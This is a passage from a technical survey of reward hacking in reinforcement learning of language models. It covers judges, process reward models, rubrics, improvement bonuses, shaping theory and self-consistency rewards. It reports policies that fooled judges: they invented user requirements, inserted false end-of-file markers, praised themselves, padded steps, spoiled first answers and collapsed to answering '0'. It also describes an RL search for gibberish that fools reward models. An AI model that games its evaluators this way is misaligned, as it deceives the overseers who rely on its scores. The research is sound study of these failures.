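Another possible explanation is how the reasoning judges learned. Liu and colleagues trained several variants, and the table shows each one's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of responses. Agreement is given as Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score of the policies |
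|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
| Non-reasoning, 14B, with the gold judge's criteria | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
| Reasoning, 4B, without distillation | 85.1 | Rises, then falls |
| Reasoning, 8B, without distillation | 86.0 | Rises, then falls |
| Reasoning, 4B, with distillation | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| Reasoning, 8B, with distillation | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

A judge's agreement with the gold judge is a poor guide to whether policies trained with it will improve or hack the reward. The distilled 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge less often than the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge did, yet only the distilled judge produced policies with steadily rising gold scores. Reasoning without distillation was not enough to produce such policies. Shorter reasoning also gave worse results. Policies trained with a distilled 8-billion-parameter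 judge showed clear reward hacking when the judge used about 43 tokens per verdict. Policies trained with a version that used about 200 tokens did better, but on average they did not match those trained with the full version, which used about 980.

Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning makes a judge more effective. The same results could also mean that the judge learned the gold judge's mistakes along with its reasoning, so a policy that exploits those mistakes fools both. A judge trained in another way has different flaws, so exploiting them lowers the gold score and makes the hacking visible. The experiment can't fully separate these interpretations because its only independent measure of quality was the researchers' own reading.

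Raychev and colleagues' results favoured verdict-only judges, while Liu and colleagues' favoured judges that reason. The choice of gold judge matters for this disagreement. Raychev and colleagues used a gold judge that gave only verdicts, Liu and colleagues used one that reasoned, and in both experiments the judges that seemed better were those that most resembled the gold judge.

### The exploit carries over to another judge

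Shared training can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama policy also fooled GPT-4.1, which had no part in the experiment. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1, by default, compares a model's responses with a baseline model's. On the 250 creative writing prompts, the policy won 89.6 per cent of comparisons with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, after an adjustment for length and formatting. DeepSeek-R1 scored 89.2 per cent and OpenAI's o3 scored 92.4 per cent. On the benchmark's 500 harder prompts, mostly about programming and mathematics, the policy scored only 39.1 per cent. The Qwen policies scored lower than the Llama policy, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the starting models explain the difference.

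A second Llama policy was trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, as the benchmark does more closely than the earlier setup. It scored 90.8 per cent on creative writing and 86.2 per cent on the harder prompts, where o3 scored 86.8. The policy added requirements to the user's request that its own response already met, inserted false end-of-file markers and repeatedly praised itself. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the added requirements as the user's own and marked down the other model for ignoring them.

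Using more judges may help less than expected. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine leading models overlapped so much that the models together were worth about two independent votes.

### Process reward models

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. In principle, this should prevent a policy from earning a reward for a lucky guess or an empty opening. But the model learns what a valid step looks like from labels that contain errors. Gupta and Joshi report that about 20 per cent of the labels in PRM800K, a set of human judgments on mathematical steps, are wrong.

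A policy can also exploit how step scores are combined into one reward. Suppose a solution has four steps that score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and the reward is their average, 0.7. Adding six obvious restatements that score 0.95 each raises the average to 0.85 without fixing the faulty step. Using the lowest score as the reward would remove this incentive, but a policy could still gain by making the faulty step look convincing.

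Agrawal and colleagues used a process reward model's score as the reward for whole solutions. Gupta and Joshi report that the reward rose while true performance declined, and that in a run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.11 to 31.16 per cent. This did not happen when the process reward model scored only groups in which every final answer was wrong.

Another study in the survey tested process reward models with gradient attacks, which use a model's internal calculations to find small changes to the text that raise its score. One model resisted these attacks, but a policy later exploited it during training. This was possible because a policy can change its whole style of writing, whereas a gradient attack usually alters individual tokens in an existing response. When the researchers rephrased the trained policy's solutions, 43 per cent of its gain in reward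 disappeared. Rephrasing should leave the logic intact, so much of the gain had come from the wording.

### Nonsense with a high score

All these exploits use readable text, even if it is useless. Some reward models also give high scores to meaningless text. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to search for such text.

A language model that writes fluently almost never samples gibberish, so ordinary training has little chance of discovering whether gibberish earns a reward. Zhang and colleagues solved this by replacing every token the policy wrote with a different one, according to a fixed table. The reward model scored the scrambled text, and training reinforced the policy's original tokens. In one version, the table was a random shuffle of the vocabulary. In the other, the policy and the reward model came from different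 families, and the researchers decoded the policy's token numbers using the reward model's vocabulary.

They attacked two 8-billion-parameter reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one based on Llama and the other on Qwen. The Llama version had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models. For comparison, they also scored answers by GPT-5 and sequences of random tokens:

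| Text | Llama version: mean score | Scored above GPT-5 | Qwen version: mean score | Scored above GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Trained policy, other model's numbering | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Trained policy, random shuffle | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

The high-scoring texts mixed code fragments, punctuation and words from several languages, often repeated many times. Random tokens scored low, so the reward models don't simply favour unfamiliar input. The policy had to find particular sequences. Before training, its shuffled responses to the Llama version had an average score of −18.15. Scores also depended on length. With the other model's numbering, the first 1,792 tokens of the responses averaged about 7, but the full 2,048 tokens averaged more than 30.

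This attack shows that even the top-ranked model on a benchmark can fail badly on text unlike the benchmark's. The attack was deliberate and used no KL penalty, so an ordinary policy might not learn the same behavior.

### Wrong verdicts and badly written rubrics

A rubric divides a judgment into specific criteria, and the judge decides whether the response meets each one. The score can be misleading because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the rubric omits one. For example, a medical rubric might ask whether the response tells the patient to see a doctor, and the judge might credit a response that doesn't. Even if the judge applies every criterion correctly, the score is misleading when a response meets them all but also recommends a dangerous dose that the rubric never mentions.

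Judges make mistakes, usually by accepting what they should reject. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared a weak judge with a panel of stronger models. According to Gupta and Joshi, the weak judge had 10.3 per cent false positives and 6.8 per cent false negatives on medical criteria, and 19.8 and 4.4 per cent on scientific ones. In another study, 18 judges assessed the harder half of a set of disputed criteria. Their balanced accuracy ranged from 55.65 to 84.81 per cent, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

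As the previous section described, the weak judge was wrong about a growing share of the medical criteria it newly credited during training. Training with a strong judge showed no such trend, but other judges that assessed responses without a rubric still preferred the original model to the trained one on 78.4 per cent of prompts. The policy had become better at meeting the criteria but, in these judges' view, worse at answering the question. These judges were also language models and may have had their own biases, but a rubric that omits important qualities would produce the same result.

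More accurate verdicts therefore solve only part of the problem, and they are hard to achieve. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, criteria that the gold judge wrote for each prompt raised the agreement of an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge from 41.7 to 60.9. They raised the agreement of the fine-tuned version in the table from 87.8 to 89.7, but the policies still exploited that judge. Gupta and Joshi cite a checklist judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models on RewardBench, an earlier test of reward models, but trained better policies.

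Policies trained with rubrics written without a reference answer scored 32.0 on HealthBench, compared with 35.9 for rubrics written with one. In a separate experiment, reversing the criteria lowered a policy's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving some out caused only a gradual decline. Omitting a quality from the rubric is less harmful if that quality tends to improve along with the others, but it is dangerous when the policy can raise its reward by sacrificing it, as with the padded explanations in Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment.

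## What changes when the reward is improvement in estimated accuracy?

The rewards described so far score a finished response, whereas an improvement signal scores the change from one version to another. Designers use such signals to teach models to correct themselves, criticise other models' work or reason in useful steps. They may also use them because some of an estimator's mistakes cancel when it scores both versions. But a policy that writes its own first draft can earn more by writing a bad one.

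### Which errors cancel

The proxy reward of a response is its true reward plus the amount by which the estimator overrates it, or $\tilde r(y) = r^*(y) + e(y)$. For a first answer $y_1$ and a revision $y_2$,

$$\tilde r(y_2) - \tilde r(y_1) = \big[r^*(y_2) - r^*(y_1)\big] + \big[e(y_2) - e(y_1)\big].$$

Measured improvement is true improvement plus the change in the judge's error between the two scores. A judge that overrates everything by 0.2, or marks one topic leniently, still measures improvement correctly because the error is the same in both scores and cancels. This benefit is smaller than it seems, because group-normalised advantages are already unaffected by an error that is the same for every response to a prompt.

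Errors specific to one answer remain, and the improvement signal includes those from both answers. If each answer's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the two errors have correlation $c$, their difference has variance $2\sigma^2(1-c)$. The improvement signal is therefore less noisy than a single score only if $c$ exceeds 0.5. Two drafts that share most of their text may well meet that condition, but a draft and a complete rewrite may not.

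Suppose that a frozen model writes the first answer and the policy writes only the revision. The first answer's score is then a baseline that the policy can't affect, and its contribution to the expected gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_2 \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\tilde r(y_1)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\big] = \tilde r(y_1)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_{y_2} \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) = 0,$$

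because the probabilities of all possible revisions always add up to 1. On average, then, rewarding improvement over a fixed draft trains the policy in the same direction as rewarding the final score. In GRPO the two are identical if every response in a group revises the same draft. The policy also has the same reasons as before to exploit the judge of the final answer.

### Three ways to manufacture a gain

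If the policy writes both answers, its expected reward is the average score of its revisions minus the average score of its first answers. Training can raise that difference from either end. The table shows a policy that starts with 60 per cent of its first answers correct, and a verifier that accepts or rejects each answer:

| What the policy does | First answers correct | First answers accepted | Final answers correct | Final answers accepted | Average reward |
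|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improves its answers | 60% | 60% | 70% | 70% | 0.10 |
| Spoils its first answers | 0% | 0% | 70% | 70% | 0.70 |
| Disguises its first answers | 60% | 0% | 70% | 70% | 0.70 |
| Inflates its final answers | 60% | 60% | 60% | 100% | 0.40 |

Deliberately making the first answer worse earns seven times as much reward as honest improvement, even though the verifier makes no mistakes. A perfect estimator doesn't prevent this because the problem comes from rewarding improvement.

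Disguising a first answer means making a correct answer look wrong. A policy could write "180 minutes" for a checker that expects "3 hours", then convert the units in its revision. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, because the policy was rewarded for avoiding them. An improvement signal rewards the policy for triggering them in the first answer, so the definition of an exploitable error must include them.

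Inflating the final answer is the familiar kind of reward hacking.

### Many small gains add up to one

A scheme can also reward each of many steps for the improvement it makes. If $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$ are successive states of the work, the rewards form a telescoping sum, in which each intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\tilde r(s_{t+1}) - \tilde r(s_t)\big] = \tilde r(s_T) - \tilde r(s_0).$$

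Estimates of 0.4, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.9 give rewards of 0.3, −0.2 and 0.4. These add up to 0.5, which is the last estimate minus the first, regardless of the estimates in between. If improvement is the only reward and the policy can't affect the starting point, the policy maximizes its total reward by maximizing the final estimate. Errors in the intermediate estimates cancel out of the total, but an error in the final estimate counts in full.

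The cancellation works only if losses count as much as gains. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it learned to circle the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. In Klassen's simplified version, every move subtracts 1 from the reward and a move towards the goal also adds 3. A move forward and a move back then give a total of 1, so the cyclist can keep gaining reward by repeating them. If a move back subtracts an extra 3, the total is −2.

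### When shaping preserves the best policy

The second version of the cyclist's reward is an example of potential-based shaping. A potential $\Phi(s)$ is any numerical score for a state, such as an estimate of how close it is to success. The designer keeps the original reward and adds

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

each time action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at most 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this addition leaves the optimal policy unchanged. They also proved that any other kind of added reward for transitions may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the task.

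The proof uses the telescoping sum. From any starting state $s$, shaping lowers the expected total reward of every policy by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the order of the policies doesn't change. Klassen points out that a nearly optimal policy therefore stays nearly optimal too. The theorem holds even if the potential is completely wrong, but a good potential speeds up learning and a bad one can slow it down.

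The theorem permits an improvement bonus based on a flawed estimator only if its conditions are met. In episodes of finite length, the potential of every final state must be zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains. Without discounting, the bonuses then add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the policy does. In practice, the designer has to subtract the final estimate from the reward when the response ends. A policy whose drafts score 0.4 and then 0.7 receives a bonus of 0.3, followed by a deduction of 0.7. If the designer omits the deduction, the final estimate stays in the reward and the policy can exploit the estimator's errors.

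The theorem also requires the shaping term to use the same discount as the original reward. Sources differ on whether the potential may change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* cites a 2012 proof that it may, whereas *Length Value Model* (2026) says the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential changes along with the policy. Much of the difference disappears within a single response, where the sum telescopes as long as the score added on reaching a state equals the score subtracted on leaving it. Updating the potential between responses keeps these scores equal, but updating it partway through a response can make them differ. They also differ if a language-model judge gives the same draft 0.7 on one reading and 0.6 on the next, unless the designer stores the first score and reuses it.

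Finally, under the theorem, shaping preserves the best policy for the original reward, whatever that reward is. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes adding a learned shaping term to a reward model. Even when the theorem applies, shaping preserves only the policy that the reward model scores highest, and that policy may hack the reward model.

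### Self-correction and the progress bonus

Language models used to be bad at correcting themselves without outside help. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to check its answers to mathematics problems for errors and rewrite them. Its accuracy fell from 52.6 to 41.4 per cent because it made far more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct.

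Rewarding the second attempt in the ordinary way made both attempts more accurate, but the gap between them did not grow. The policy learned to give its best answer first and then leave it alone, which earns as much on the training problems as real self-correction does. Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, tries to make this shortcut less attractive. In its first stage, the policy earns a reward only for its second attempt, while a strong KL penalty keeps its first attempts close to the original model's. In the second stage, both attempts earn a reward, and the second also earns a bonus for progress. With $r_1$ and $r_2$ equal to 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the total is

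$$r_1 + r_2 + \alpha(r_2 - r_1) = (1-\alpha)\,r_1 + (1+\alpha)\,r_2.$$

Kumar and colleagues recommend a value of $\alpha$ above 1, which makes the coefficient of the first answer negative:

| First attempt, second attempt | No bonus | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong, right | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| Right, wrong | 1 | 0 | −9 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

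The bonus is a difference in potential, but the final score is never subtracted, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the original objective is preserved. With a large $\alpha$, the policy gets the most reward by answering wrongly and then correctly. If the first attempt's tokens receive credit only for $r_1$, the policy has no incentive to spoil that attempt, but if they receive credit for the total reward, the incentive remains in full.

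The published results show little sign of sacrifice. Kumar and colleagues tested variants of the method on 500 problems from the MATH dataset:

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| SCoRe without the first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| Single attempts only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |

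First answers were equally accurate with and without the bonus. In both cases they were 1.8 points less accurate than after training on single attempts, a difference of nine problems. On the HumanEval programming problems, first-attempt accuracy fell from 53.7 to 52.4 per cent, while second-attempt accuracy rose from 56.7 to 64.6. The drop in first-attempt accuracy is two problems out of 164, too few to count as evidence of spoiling.

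On MATH, SCoRe raised the change in accuracy between attempts by 15.6 points, mostly because the model replaced fewer correct answers with wrong ones. The share of problems on which it did so fell by 14.4 points. The share on which it corrected a wrong answer rose by only 1.2 points, although it had fewer wrong answers to correct.

### Looking for sacrificed first answers

Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, observed a policy spoiling its first answers in their own codebase and built checks for this exploit into a study of how models respond to disagreement. Their policy answers a question, argues against that answer in a separate context, then rules on the argument and gives a final answer. They aim to make it keep a correct answer under pressure and abandon a wrong one.

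A correct first answer earns 1, a correct final answer earns 1 and a correct ruling earns 0.4. The reward for the final answer doubles if both the first answer and the opposing answer were wrong, since the policy then has to find the solution itself. The reward for the first answer is just large enough that the policy gains nothing by deliberately getting it wrong to trigger the doubling. The policy earns 2.4 if it gets everything right. It also earns 2.4 if it spoils the first answer, the opposing answer is wrong, and its ruling and final answer are correct, but only 1.4 if the opposing answer is right.

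After training, the average accuracy of first answers over nine benchmarks rose from 53.3 to 55.6 per cent for Qwen3-8B and from 27.0 to 36.9 per cent for Google's Gemma-2 9B. Most of this rise is a general effect of training and could hide a small loss in first-answer accuracy, so policies trained in other ways on the same data are a better comparison. Their first answers were 54.1 to 55.3 per cent correct for Qwen and 32.9 to 37.1 per cent for Gemma, so any hidden loss is likely to be small.

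One of those other policies came from a rerun of SCoRe with $\alpha = 10$. Its first answers also became more accurate than the original model's, despite the strong incentive in the table above. On Gemma, however, 4.8 to 5.4 per cent of its first attempts had an unusable format, while the rate was below 2 per cent for first and final answers everywhere else. An unusable answer counts as wrong, so this could be a mild case of disguise. It could equally be neglect, because the first stage of SCoRe does not reward the first attempt. The runs were short, at 250 steps for Qwen and 100 for Gemma, and the exploit might have appeared in a longer one.

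Abbasloo and Cheng also checked whether the policy was copying its opponent. The final answer matched the opponent's 69.3 per cent of the time when only the first answer earned a reward, and 39.3 to 41.9 per cent of the time when correct rulings also earned one.

### Critics and a judge that remembers

A critic comments on an answer so that its author, or another model, can revise it. Its natural reward is the improvement in estimated accuracy from the draft to the revision. If the critic doesn't write the draft, it can't make the draft worse to inflate the improvement, and the draft's score drops out of the expected gradient as before. The critic can still raise its reward by recommending whatever the judge overrates, such as a confident closing sentence, which may raise the reward as much as pointing out the mistake would.

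If one model writes both the draft and the critique, and training reinforces both turns, the critic's reward again favours drafts that are easy to improve. Abbasloo and Cheng avoid this by never rewarding the turn in which the policy argues against itself. This also removes the incentive to raise weak objections.

An early experiment showed that measured improvement can be wrong even without any training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5, now an old model, play both author and judge of college application essays. The judge gave feedback and a score from 1 to 10, the author rewrote the essay, and the cycle ran five times. The researchers started from 23 essays written by people and hired 23 annotators with backgrounds in the humanities. Three annotators scored each version without seeing the other versions.

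The judge and the annotators agreed fairly well on the original essays. Over the revisions, the judge's scores rose far above the annotators' scores, and the annotators rated the last version lower than the one before it. Grammar and punctuation were the only criteria on which both sets of scores kept rising. In the formula, $e(y_1)$ was small and $e(y_2)$ had grown.

The gap between the judge's scores and the annotators' grew mainly because of what the judge had seen. When a second copy of GPT-3.5 scored each essay without the earlier conversation, its scores stayed close to the annotators'. The gap was also not statistically significant when the author and the judge saw different numbers of past versions, and it was widest when both saw the last three. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads the author and the judge to misread the marking criteria in the same way. GPT-4 inflated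 its scores less, but the study never used different models as author and judge.

Designers who reward improvement should therefore have the same judge score both versions, each in a fresh context. Two judges would have different biases, which wouldn't cancel when one score is subtracted from the other.

### Progress rewards for reasoning steps

A process reward model can supply an improvement signal if it estimates, after each step of a solution, the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. The reward for each step is then the change in that estimate. This removes the incentive to pad created by averaging step scores, because an obvious restatement doesn't change the chance of success and so gets no reward. The policy also can't gain by making a mistake and then repairing it, since the mistake reduces the total reward by as much as the repair increases it.

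The first measurement takes place before the policy has written anything, so the policy can't lower its baseline by deliberately giving a bad first answer. But a designer can easily lose this protection by rewarding increases in the estimate without penalizing decreases, perhaps to encourage exploration. A policy that repeatedly moves the estimate from 0.6 to 0.3 and back then receives a reward of 0.3 per cycle, which is the same exploit the cyclist used.

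*A Reminder of its Brittleness* (2023) gives a related result for agents that follow written instructions. If the subgoal detector is perfect, rewarding each newly completed subgoal is approximately potential-based and preserves the optimal policy. An imperfect detector triggers rewards for subgoals the agent hasn't reached, and if nothing later cancels those rewards, the agent can collect them without making progress.

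*Length Value Model* applies potential-based reward shaping to response length. Its potential comes from a model that predicts length at each token, and the shaping reward spreads information about the ending across individual tokens without making shortness a goal. As with progress rewards in general, the policy gets feedback earlier but still optimizes the final reward, so whether it learns the right thing still depends on the quality of that reward.

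### Advisers paid for a reader's accuracy

An adviser writes an argument or explanation to help a reader answer a question, and its reward is the reader's accuracy afterwards minus their accuracy before. This is a sound measure of help on that question if the designer tests the reader before the adviser has written anything and marks both answers against trusted labels. But the reward depends heavily on the reader. Abbasloo and Cheng put 327 questions to two models and showed each model opposing arguments from 17 sources. After reading them, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 68.2 to 63.5 per cent, while Gemma-2 9B's rose from 40.1 to 52.1 per cent. The sources were not rewarded for improvement, but such a reward would have averaged about −0.05 with Qwen and +0.12 with Gemma, for nearly the same set of sources.

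An adviser can earn more reward from a weak reader, because that reader has more room to improve. If the adviser can choose its readers or influence what they believe before the first test, it has an incentive to pick confused readers or to confuse them. When sessions repeat, each one starts where the last one ended. If the designer counts every loss, the adviser gains nothing by confusing the reader in one session and correcting it in the next, because the loss cancels the gain. If sessions that go badly don't count, the adviser can earn reward by repeating this cycle.

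Without trusted labels, the designer might base the adviser's reward on the reader's confidence, or on a judge's verdict on the reader's answer, instead of on the reader's accuracy. This rewards persuasion, and readers can be easy to persuade. When Gemma was initially right and the challenger was wrong, Gemma ended on the correct answer only 25.1 per cent of the time.

### Comparing the remedies

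No single remedy covers all three ways of manufacturing a gain:

| Remedy | Spoiled first answer | Disguised first answer | Inflated final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frozen model writes the first answer | Prevents it | Prevents it | No effect |
| The judge marks each answer in a fresh context | No effect | No effect | Removes inflation caused by the history |
| The first answer earns at least as much as the bonus takes away | Removes the incentive | Removes the incentive | No effect |
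| The bonus depends on a correct final answer | No effect | No effect | Helps if the check is reliable |

Frozen first answers can stop matching the mistakes a model makes as it trains. When Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned a model on corrections to a fixed set of answers, it became better at correcting answers from that set but worse at correcting its own, because its mistakes had changed during training. Refreshing the frozen model from time to time should reduce the mismatch.

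Rewarding the first answer separately can remove the incentive to spoil it. If this adds $w r_1$, the total reward is $(w - \alpha)\,r_1 + (1+\alpha)\,r_2$, and the policy gains nothing by spoiling the first answer once $w$ is at least $\alpha$. The reward is then an ordinary weighted sum of the two answers' scores and could be written without an improvement term. If $\alpha$ exceeds $w$, the bonus rewards worse first answers. The improvement form can still divide credit between the two attempts more usefully.

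Correctness gating makes secondary rewards depend on a correct answer. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, developed a gate after a search agent exploited a five-part reward. Two parts rewarded answers for matching the reference (measured by F1) and for being supported by the retrieved text, and the other three penalised excessive, repeated or malformed searches. Because the agent could collect the easier parts without answering correctly, its training reward was near 0.50 at step 1,000, even though exact matches with the reference had fallen from 26.8 per cent at step 500 to 19.9 per cent. After a collapse at step 1,302, doubling the maximum response length only delayed the next collapse to step 1,416.

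Verma then multiplied the secondary parts, $B$, by a factor that depends on F1:

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,B, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The factor is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Verma reports that the hacking stopped, though the only evidence is his own runs. The advantage of a smooth gate over an on-off switch is that partly correct answers earn partial credit. Verma prefers it partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but this doesn't matter because the policy gradient never differentiates the reward. The gate works poorly on very hard tasks, where F1 is almost always zero and the secondary rewards almost never take effect. It also exempts wrong answers from the penalties for wasteful searching.

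The same exemption would weaken a gated improvement bonus. Multiplied by $r_2$, SCoRe's bonus still rewards the policy for turning a wrong answer into a right one, even if the policy spoiled the first answer on purpose. But the extra penalty for turning a right answer into a wrong one disappears, and most of SCoRe's gain came from making that mistake less often.

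## Can a model's own agreement or confidence serve as the estimator?

When a policy answers a question many times, its most frequent answer is often more accurate than a single attempt. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) rewards responses that match this answer. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the most frequent answer among 64 responses to each question, then trained on 32 of those responses. The method needs no answer key, so a developer can train a model on the same questions it has to answer.

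### A wrong majority with mostly correct rewards

Suppose the correct answer is 12 and eight responses give 15, 15, 12, 7, 9, 20, 31 and 40. The answer 15 wins the vote, so two wrong responses receive a reward and the correct one doesn't. The other five are wrong and rightly get zero reward, so five of the eight rewards are correct. In general, if a share $m$ of responses give the wrong majority answer and a share $c$ give the correct one, the share of correct rewards is $1 - m - c$.

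TTRL is the study mentioned earlier in which 92 per cent of the rewards were correct even though most of the majority answers were wrong. It used Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the policy on the AIME 2024 problems, and the model's most common answer made up only 16.6 per cent of its responses.

Mostly correct rewards can still produce a harmful update. In the group above, each 15 has an advantage of 1.73 and every other response, including the 12, has −0.58, so training on this question promotes a wrong answer. The method may still work overall because correct majorities on different questions tend to reinforce the same sound reasoning, while wrong ones have little in common.

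The protection disappears as the answers converge:

| Responses with the wrong majority answer | Correct responses | Other wrong responses | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 of 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 of 8 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 of 8 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 8 |

In the last row, every advantage is zero, so training on that question stops with the wrong answer in place.

Rewarding agreement pushes the policy down this table. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) consider a policy fully optimised against one round of votes, with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. If the majority answer had probability $p$ before the round and $p'$ after it, then

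$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts at 30 per cent reaches 54 per cent after one round and 76 per cent after two. Real training moves in the same direction, but only part of the way in each round. When He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, using a related confidence reward, 22 runs only strengthened the answer the model already preferred. In the other three, the answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

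### The gains on small sets

Zuo and colleagues trained and tested each model on the same unlabelled benchmark. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after training. AMC is an easier competition than AIME, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
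| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using its own majority votes as labels, and it improved on MATH-500 almost as much as when they trained it on the true answers. When they trained a smaller model the same way, its single attempts at AMC problems became over 20 points more accurate than its majority vote had been before training. The smaller model had therefore done more than learn to repeat its first votes, because its votes became better labels as it improved.

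The method depends on the model's prior knowledge. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 45.4 points on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and 16.8 on the hardest. Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8 per cent to zero on AIME.

Correct labels can't fully explain the gains. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which its initial majority answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 steps every majority label was wrong, yet the model had improved on AIME and AMC problems outside the training set. Some of the improvement may come from learning to finish within the token limit. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average response shrank from 2,339 to 624 tokens during TTRL. The limit was 3,072, so many of its early responses were probably cut off. Contamination may also explain some of the gains in the Qwen2.5-Math models.

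### Longer runs on larger sets

He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority voting on DAPO-17k, about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first the model matched or beat one trained on the true answers. Then the share of correct rewards and the accuracy on separate tests both fell, while the majority-vote reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report that the share of correct rewards in one such run fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps. Varying the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of responses changed when the decline happened, but nearly every configuration eventually got worse. The most stable settings lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

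The number of problems mattered more. In runs of 600 steps, policies trained on 32 or 128 problems remained stable, but those trained on 512 or more collapsed. He and colleagues suggest that a policy can memorise answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour. The policy's KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 after training on 32 problems and about twice that with 512. However, a policy that remains stable on a small set does not necessarily improve. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's answers to AIME 2024 converged much faster under majority voting than under true labels, without a matching gain in accuracy.

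*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example of a collapsed policy. At step 846, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, but gave "0" as its final answer. It also answered "0" after deriving the right formula for the top speed of a wheel. The responses in each group all agreed, so each received the full reward. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), a policy trained by majority vote also learned to answer "0" after correct reasoning.

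This collapse is worse than the one in He and colleagues' proof, which assumes that the majority answer to each question never changes. "0" was surely not the initial majority answer to every science problem. A policy that uses the same parameters for thousands of questions can secure agreement by giving the same answer to all of them, which may be easier than settling on a separate answer for each. The change can be abrupt. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that the reward and the KL divergence jumped at about the time accuracy on separate tests collapsed.

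Average accuracy can also hide losses before a collapse. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which three models lost the ability to solve 21.6 per cent of problems during majority-vote training and learned to solve only 0.7 per cent, even though their single-attempt accuracy stayed level or rose.

### Confidence as a reward

A confidence reward doesn't need a vote, because it scores each response by how sure the policy was while writing it. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) uses self-certainty, which compares the policy's probabilities for the next token with a uniform distribution $U$ over the whole vocabulary. For a response $y$ with $|y|$ tokens, it is

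$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

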